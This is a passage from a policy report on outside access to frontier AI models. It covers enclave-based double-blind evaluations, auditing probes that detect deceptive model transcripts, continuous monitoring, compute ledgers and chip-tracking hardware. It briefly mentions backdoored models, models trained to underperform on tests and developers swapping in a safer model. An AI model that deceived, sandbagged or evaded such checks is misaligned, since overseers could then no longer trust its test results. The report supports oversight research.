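FrontierMath requires only a model's answers, but other tests require more access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer explains | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
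| AL1 (black-box) | Read the model's answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training | Its standing instructions to the model, its safeguards, and broadly what it trained the model on | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | See how probable the model finds each word, retrain it on the evaluator's own data, and see how its safety filters respond | How it ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
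| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change the model's internal signals | What is in the training data, and its full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

An evaluator might want a model's word probabilities as well as its answers. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator that gets only answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that reply. With word probabilities, it can calculate the chance of the reply directly by multiplying the probabilities of the words. But these probabilities can also help an evaluator work out the model's size and design, which developers like to keep secret.

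The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues think their access levels match the code's three standards: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week, so practice has fallen short of even the lowest level in at least one respect. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, but Charnock and colleagues thought developers could clearly provide AL2.

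Developers' fears about access have some basis. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, convened a task force of evaluators, AI companies and security specialists to map the risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access. The table shows some of their ratings, with a dash where a risk doesn't apply.

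| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing the training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |

Changing a model's internals is the riskiest form of access overall, and asking it questions is among the safest. Even questions carry some risk, because a competitor can train a copy on the model's answers. Hurel and colleagues call these risk ratings indicative, since companies rarely disclose incidents. They cite one from 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the complete weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

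Google supported the project, and the project's list of risks reflects a developer's concerns. The list has no category for a developer that trains on an evaluator's questions. The task force does recommend secure enclaves to prevent theft and leaks, and these can also protect the evaluator's secrets.

### How a double-blind evaluation works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that exists only while the enclave is running. The manufacturer also burns secret numbers into each chip, which are used to sign a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software in the enclave. Outsiders can check this signature but not forge it, so they can check what the software is before sending it any data.

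Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and then deletes everything. One of them starts the program in an enclave, both check the signed hash, and then each sends in their balance.

Testing a model is harder because the program itself contains secrets. The developer's code shows how its model works, and the evaluator's code may show how the evaluator scores answers. Each side needs assurance about code it can't fully read. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each party black out parts of its code, while the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. These functions do simple operations such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, and none can send data out. The evaluator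 then knows that the developer's hidden code can't leak the test questions, without knowing what that code calculates.

A complete test has seven steps:

1. The developer provides a mock version of its model, which accepts questions and returns answers in the same format as the real one. The evaluator uses it to write and debug its test.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
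3. Each party asks for the signed hash and compares it with the hash of the software they agreed on.
4. The developer sends in its weights and code, and the evaluator its questions and code, both over encrypted connections.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as an overall score, to one or both parties.
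7. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The limited output in step 6 protects the weights. A score between 0 and 200 fits into a single byte, so it can't reveal much of a model with billions of numbers. An information barrier for warheads works on the same principle, but certification and authentication are easier here because both sides can check the same signed hash at the moment of use.

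### The pilot on a Gemini model

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it had tried such a test on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare letting a developer see the test questions to letting a student see the exam paper early. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British AI institute used only public material. It ran GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked revealing a secret.

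This time, MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks, supplied questions it had kept in reserve and that no model had ever processed. The questions were meant to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted them, and the test ran on a single Nvidia processor in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

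In the MLCommons test, AVERI received the model's encrypted replies, decrypted them and had its staff grade them, so the enclave released the replies themselves rather than only a total score. This exposed no more of the model than ordinary questioning does, and it avoided the biased automatic graders that are a problem in other safety tests. Trask and colleagues don't publish any scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure but not about how safe the model is.

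They estimate that the extra computing would lengthen a test by less than 5 per cent, or under five hours for a 100-hour test. They took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia post and did not measure it in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. Larger models will need many processors working together in linked enclaves, which they did not try in the pilot.

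### What each side still has to trust

If the manufacturer leaked the chip's secrets or certified a false key, someone could produce the signature without a genuine enclave. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection, so the guarantee is strong only for users who think such collusion unlikely. In the pilot, however, Google was both the cloud company and the developer. Its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, so AVERI relied partly on Google for the evidence that Google could not see AVERI's questions. Running the next test in another company's cloud would make collusion harder.

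Both sides also have to trust the shared software. A matching hash proves which program the enclave is running, but that program may still contain mistakes. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems in an enclave system that Meta had built to keep WhatsApp messages private even from itself. Eight were serious enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy protection.

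The pilot fell short of its design in two ways. Rewriting Gemini to use only open functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and had to accept an incomplete list of permitted functions. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its published source and get the same hash. An evaluator with more valuable questions, such as a government institute testing a model's knowledge of weapons, might not accept these gaps.

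The evaluator also can't be sure which model it has tested. The signed hash covers the software but not the weights, which are the developer's secret, so a developer could submit a more cautious model than the one it sells. The enclave could release a hash of the weights along with the score. That would commit the developer to one model, but customers would also need proof that this model was answering them. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype in which the model serving customers also runs in an enclave and users can verify that it passed the audit. A developer would then have to run its everyday service in an enclave, which is a much bigger commitment than a single test.

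### When more data can replace deeper access

An enclave could also run white-box tests, reading the model's internal signals and releasing only a result. Developers would have more code to review and more to worry about, so it matters how much deeper access improves a test. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. For example, a hidden backdoor may be very hard to find from a model's answers, however much the evaluator knows about the model's training.

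In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied the probes' access to the model's internals, the number of queries they learned from, and their size, and ran each combination 64 times. If two combinations do equally well, an auditor can trade one resource for another.

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap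 is calculated from the model's answers, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

The second task was to catch a developer that cheats during the audit. For instance, when asked about one loan applicant, the developer might return the model's answer for a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. A probe that saw only the final decision did no better than guessing, no matter how large it was or how many queries it had. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, and seeing two of its three internal layers added another 0.11, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

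An enclave is another way to stop a developer from swapping answers, which it can do only if it controls the computer that produces them. If the evaluator has checked the software that passes its questions to the model, it knows that the answers belong to those questions without looking inside the model. In the pilot, the uninspected parts of Google's code weakened this assurance.

The third task is closest to AI safety. The probe had to detect lies in transcripts from four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers who built the dataset had told the models to deceive in some conversations and be truthful in others. Goyal and colleagues report quality on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, which is the chance that the probe scores a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. The table also converts their averages into the share of lies a probe would catch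 if it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest replies, assuming that the scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | 0.73 (22% of lies caught) | 0.90 (57%) |
| One internal layer | 0.92 (63%) | 0.98 (90%) |

A developer that refuses to reveal any internal layer can therefore make up for most of the loss by supplying thirty times as many transcripts. A developer that reveals one layer has little reason to fear requests for more, because each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Larger probes helped only slightly. How well extra data can replace access also depends on the model. For Mistral's model, more data could fully replace the internal layers, so a rule based on tests of one model might require too much access to another.

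These results hold only for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model that denies knowing something dangerous. On the same assumption, the share of lies caught would fall from 95 to 15 per cent. More transcripts often made the probes worse at recognising new kinds of lies, and more access did the same for one kind, perhaps because the probes had learned details of the training examples. An auditor looking for a form of deception that nobody has seen before can't count on more transcripts or more access to help.

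The first two tasks also used tiny models with five inputs, and none of the tasks gave the auditor the training data or let it change the weights, so the study doesn't refute Charnock and colleagues on backdoors. It still gives negotiators reason to ask what the auditor is trying to measure, and whether the developer would rather give it access to a layer or a few thousand more transcripts. Those questions are more useful than asking whether an auditor should have white-box access.

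### Objections that remain

If an enclave's hardware and software work as intended, a developer can no longer object that a test would let the evaluator copy its weights, and the evaluator no longer has to trust the developer not to exploit its questions. FrontierMath would have caused less suspicion if OpenAI had submitted o3 for testing in an enclave instead of receiving the problems, although Epoch would still have needed to tell its contributors who was funding the benchmark.

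If the evaluator hides its questions, the developer can't check whether they are any good. OpenAI could find the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro only because it could read them. A developer that sees only a bad score can't tell whether the model is dangerous or the test is badly written, and it doesn't learn what to fix.

To reduce this problem, the two sides could agree that the evaluator will reveal and retire a random tenth of the questions after each test. If a test has 500 questions and 30 per cent are faulty, the developer would find about 15 bad ones among the 50 it sees, which is plenty to support a challenge. The evaluator would have to keep writing new questions, since after seven tests fewer than half of the original 500 would still be secret. An independent referee could check all the questions without using any up, but both sides would have to trust the referee.

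An enclave doesn't resolve objections that have little to do with secrecy. Developers will still dislike delaying a release, and they can still negotiate over what an evaluator may publish. They can also still negotiate over which questions the evaluator may ask, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

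## Would developers accept outside monitoring that runs all the time?

A pre-release test covers a model only as it was during a few days of testing, but developers keep changing their models and the software around them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, and they want automated monitoring to watch for such changes between audits.

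Monitoring intrudes on a developer much more than a test does. Testers supply their own questions, so a test reveals nothing about the developer's customers. A monitor sees the model's actual work, so if an agent is sorting a hospital's records, the monitor may see them too. If it also covers the developer's internal use of the model, it may see experiments that competitors would pay to know about.

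A monitor can also raise an alarm at any hour, and it has far more chances to be wrong. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. If each of those 100 false alarms takes two hours to check, checking them all would take 25 people working eight-hour days. To get down to one false alarm a week, the monitor could wrongly flag only one task in seven million.

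The monitor also needs upkeep, because developers constantly rewrite their software and any change can break one that depended on the old version. Whoever built the monitor has to keep repairing it for years, and the two sides need a rule for what happens while it is down.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

The simplest way to monitor a developer continuously is to station an outside person there. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels by how much the auditor must still take on trust.

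| Level | Length | What auditors can reach | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, and a little internal information | Most of what the company tells them |
| 2 | Months at least | Some internal signals, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is deceiving them |
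| 3 | Several years | All models and training data, and any system or decision they want to examine | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4 | Continuous | Also the computing hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced visits | That nobody has a wholly new method of evasion |

Levels 1 and 2 can find mistakes and carelessness, while levels 3 and 4 are meant for a company that might be lying. At level 3, auditors review big decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company pays for the audit. Level 4 adds several independently chosen teams, rewards for whistleblowers and destructive testing of sample chips. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

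They recommended level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. (Several of the co-authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get some of this work.)

One very rough estimate is that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year. That is little for a company that would lose hundreds of millions from a delayed release, but a lot for a public inspector. At $4 million each, auditing five developers would cost $20 million a year, twice the budget of the American testing centre.

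Three members of the US House of Representatives released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them, as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains. Two rival bills would leave the testing to independent organisations.

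The draft would also let the testing centre require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Checking such a limit would require measuring the models repeatedly. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The sponsors' earlier outline, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promised strong oversight and due process for companies. How much due process protects a company will depend on how quickly it can appeal, because a model halted for six months before a hearing may be obsolete by the time the company wins.

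### What the companies say they want

Anthropic pledged to take in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also spoke in favour of independent auditors and shared standards that month.

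On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure workplace on its premises, a procedure for disputes, cooling-off periods for people who move between the two sides, and rules on publication. The assessors are to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. This is an advance on the investigation after the Hugging Face attack, from which OpenAI excluded questions about how well its safeguards had worked.

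Many researchers were still disappointed, and told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it isn't employee-level access, but gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. Employee-level access matters for monitoring in particular, because an employee who notices something odd can usually follow it up, while a visitor has to ask whether it falls within the agreed scope.

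The companies' proposals for legislation are more cautious than their pledges. Anthropic has pitched a draft bill to Congress under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found a listed type of imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to report it. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after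 a safety backlash*, 2026).

OpenAI's position is less specific. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to support independent assessments and to "facilitate monitoring and coordination", and leaves the detailed proposals on pacing AI development for later.

These statements suggest that developers object less to having outsiders present than to giving them authority. They will admit people they have chosen, under an agreement they can end. Neither pledge lets the evaluators stop anything, and Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to meet a high standard before it could.

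### A ledger for computing power

Software could report on a company's training runs without anyone sitting in the building. The quantity to report is the number of calculations in a run:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in use × seconds

Suppose 50,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days. Together they would do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The monitoring software could report only whether any run had passed an agreed limit, so the developer wouldn't have to tell an outsider this total or what the chips calculated.

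The outsider would also want to know whether the list of runs was complete. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would use computing records to confirm that there were no undisclosed runs above a threshold. This resembles the material balance at a nuclear plant. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and the logged jobs and idle time should add up to that total.

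A 1 per cent error matters much less here than at Rokkasho, where it was ten times the loss that inspectors most wanted to detect. In the data centre, it is 720,000 chip-hours, less than 1 per cent of the 108 million that the training run in the example took. Like the nuclear accounts, though, the ledger covers only what has been declared, so it leaves out any chips that the company hasn't disclosed. And if the figures come from the developer's own records, the outsider has the same problem as an inspector who shares an operator's instrument.

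Agents are harder to monitor by counting operations, because the evidence of misbehaviour is in what they write and do. OpenAI monitors its own agents, and according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An outsider with access to such a system could interrupt a customer's work by mistake, so a developer has good reason to offer outsiders reports before offering them the power to stop jobs.

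The agreements of late 2026 do not yet amount to an automatic feed to outsiders. None of the five commitments in the timetable for the White House accord requires software that reports to an outsider, and Stan notes that the outside auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. OpenAI's pilot lets outsiders evaluate its monitoring systems, which is different from receiving the alarms.

In November, OpenAI published a record of how well its successive base models predict text they have not seen. METR used those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This narrow disclosure let outsiders measure the pace of research without learning the methods. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and it could stop at any time.

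### How a chip shows where it is

Someone also has to find the chips that nobody declared. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smuggling has made Congress interested in chips that can prove their location. The usual proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
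3. The server checks the signature and the time that has passed.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

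A fast answer is therefore strong evidence, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. If congestion delays one answer in five beyond the limit, and the server tries ten times and keeps the fastest answer, a compliant chip fails only about once in ten million checks, provided the delays are independent. Often they aren't, because a damaged cable slows all ten answers. A sensible rule would treat a missed check as a reason to ask the owner about it.

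The check reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about what it calculates, so it exposes far less than a monitor that reads an agent's messages. It also can't show who is using the chip.

### Nvidia between two governments

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. On 31 July, long before the bill came to a vote, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking functions and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely.

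In an August blog post, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit a control built into the hardware. He rejected a comparison with phones that their owners can find or wipe remotely, because the owner chooses and controls that function.

Bloomberg reported in the same month that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20. They may have feared a backdoor or wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. Either way, an American proposal for a monitor was enough to make customers' governments suspicious of chips that their maker said had no monitor.

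Nvidia then kept to Reber's distinction when it announced, in December 2025, optional software that customers can install to track their own chips. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

Optional software can help inspectors find chip smugglers if most honest buyers install it, even though smugglers have no reason to. Suppose 20 of 1,000 buyers smuggle chips, none of the 20 installs the software, and 95 per cent of the others do. Of the 69 buyers without it, 29 per cent would be smugglers, compared with 2 per cent of all buyers, so inspectors could check those 69 first. But the 49 honest buyers who declined would also fall under suspicion, which would put pressure on buyers to install software that is meant to be optional.

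In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not answer questions about his account. Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as practical, but Nvidia's own optional software makes it hard to believe that the main obstacle is technical.

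The Chip Security Act would allow weaker checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it would accept inspections of data centres, statements by companies or signals from the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the text requires only "periodic" audits, while nuclear inspectors can come at short notice.

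Nvidia's bargaining position has since worsened. Hashim and colleagues report that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress at hearings in early December that he had not known of chips reaching China through a company called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Nvidia had really "counted every one" of the chips it shipped there, as Huang had said earlier in the year. Location records might have settled that question and, if Nvidia's count was right, protected the company.

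In November lawmakers were considering three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act, for the annual defence bill. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main one would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On 8 December Congress was still considering tighter controls, according to *US Congress eyes tightened chip controls after Nvidia scandal* (Digital Journal, 2026).

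### A referee inside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes hardware that could check many things besides a chip's location. A second, smaller processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read everything that goes in or out. Both would be inside a sealed case. If anyone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign its reports.

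These guarantee processors could combine their records across thousands of chips and sign a short statement, for example that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations. Outsiders would not see the exact number. The processors could also run an agreed test on a model and report only the result, or confirm that a model runs only with its safeguards in place. If the parties wished, the processors could also enforce a rule, for example by stopping a very large training run that has no licence.

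Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules. They concede that a signed test result is only as reliable as the test, and that nobody yet knows how to make tests robust against models trained to underperform on them.

The design addresses the fear of leaks fairly well, because the output can be a single agreed statement and anyone can inspect the open-source plans. But the plans don't prove that a factory followed them, so Petrie and colleagues want all parties to be able to monitor the supply chain. A buyer could also take apart a random sample of chips. If 1 per cent of 10,000 chips contained an unwanted addition, dismantling 300 would reveal at least one about 95 per cent of the time. At $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost $9 million. If only one of the 10,000 chips had been altered,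 the chance of finding it would be 3 per cent.

Britain and Norway jointly designed an information barrier for a single detector, and no one lost a market as a result. Rival states would find it harder to build AI chips together because they compete over that technology. They might be able to jointly design only the guarantee processor and its case, and leave the AI chip to its maker.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the device does next. If 10,000 chips rent for $3 an hour each, a mistaken shutdown costs $720,000 a day, while a mistaken report leads to a phone call and some embarrassment. Developers therefore have much less reason to resist a device that only reports. Petrie and colleagues make enforcement optional, and they keep the tamper-response mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

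Another part of the design amounts to a kill switch, which Nvidia and China both say they reject. To keep devices secure, the guarantee processor could require a software update every three months, for example, and block the chip if none arrived. Whoever signs the updates could then stop every chip by withholding one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could share control of the rules. If four states shared control and all four had to approve each update, any one of them could stop the others' chips by refusing. If two approvals were enough, any two states could impose a rule on the rest. Petrie and colleagues also consider a list of permitted uses that no later rule could revoke, which would limit the damage in both cases.

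A device that can only report avoids this problem. If it lost contact with its controllers, the owner would lose a certificate, but the chips would keep running. The inspector would have to rely on ordinary penalties when a report was bad or missing. Those penalties work against a company that has customers and a licence to lose, but much less well against a state that has decided to break an agreement.
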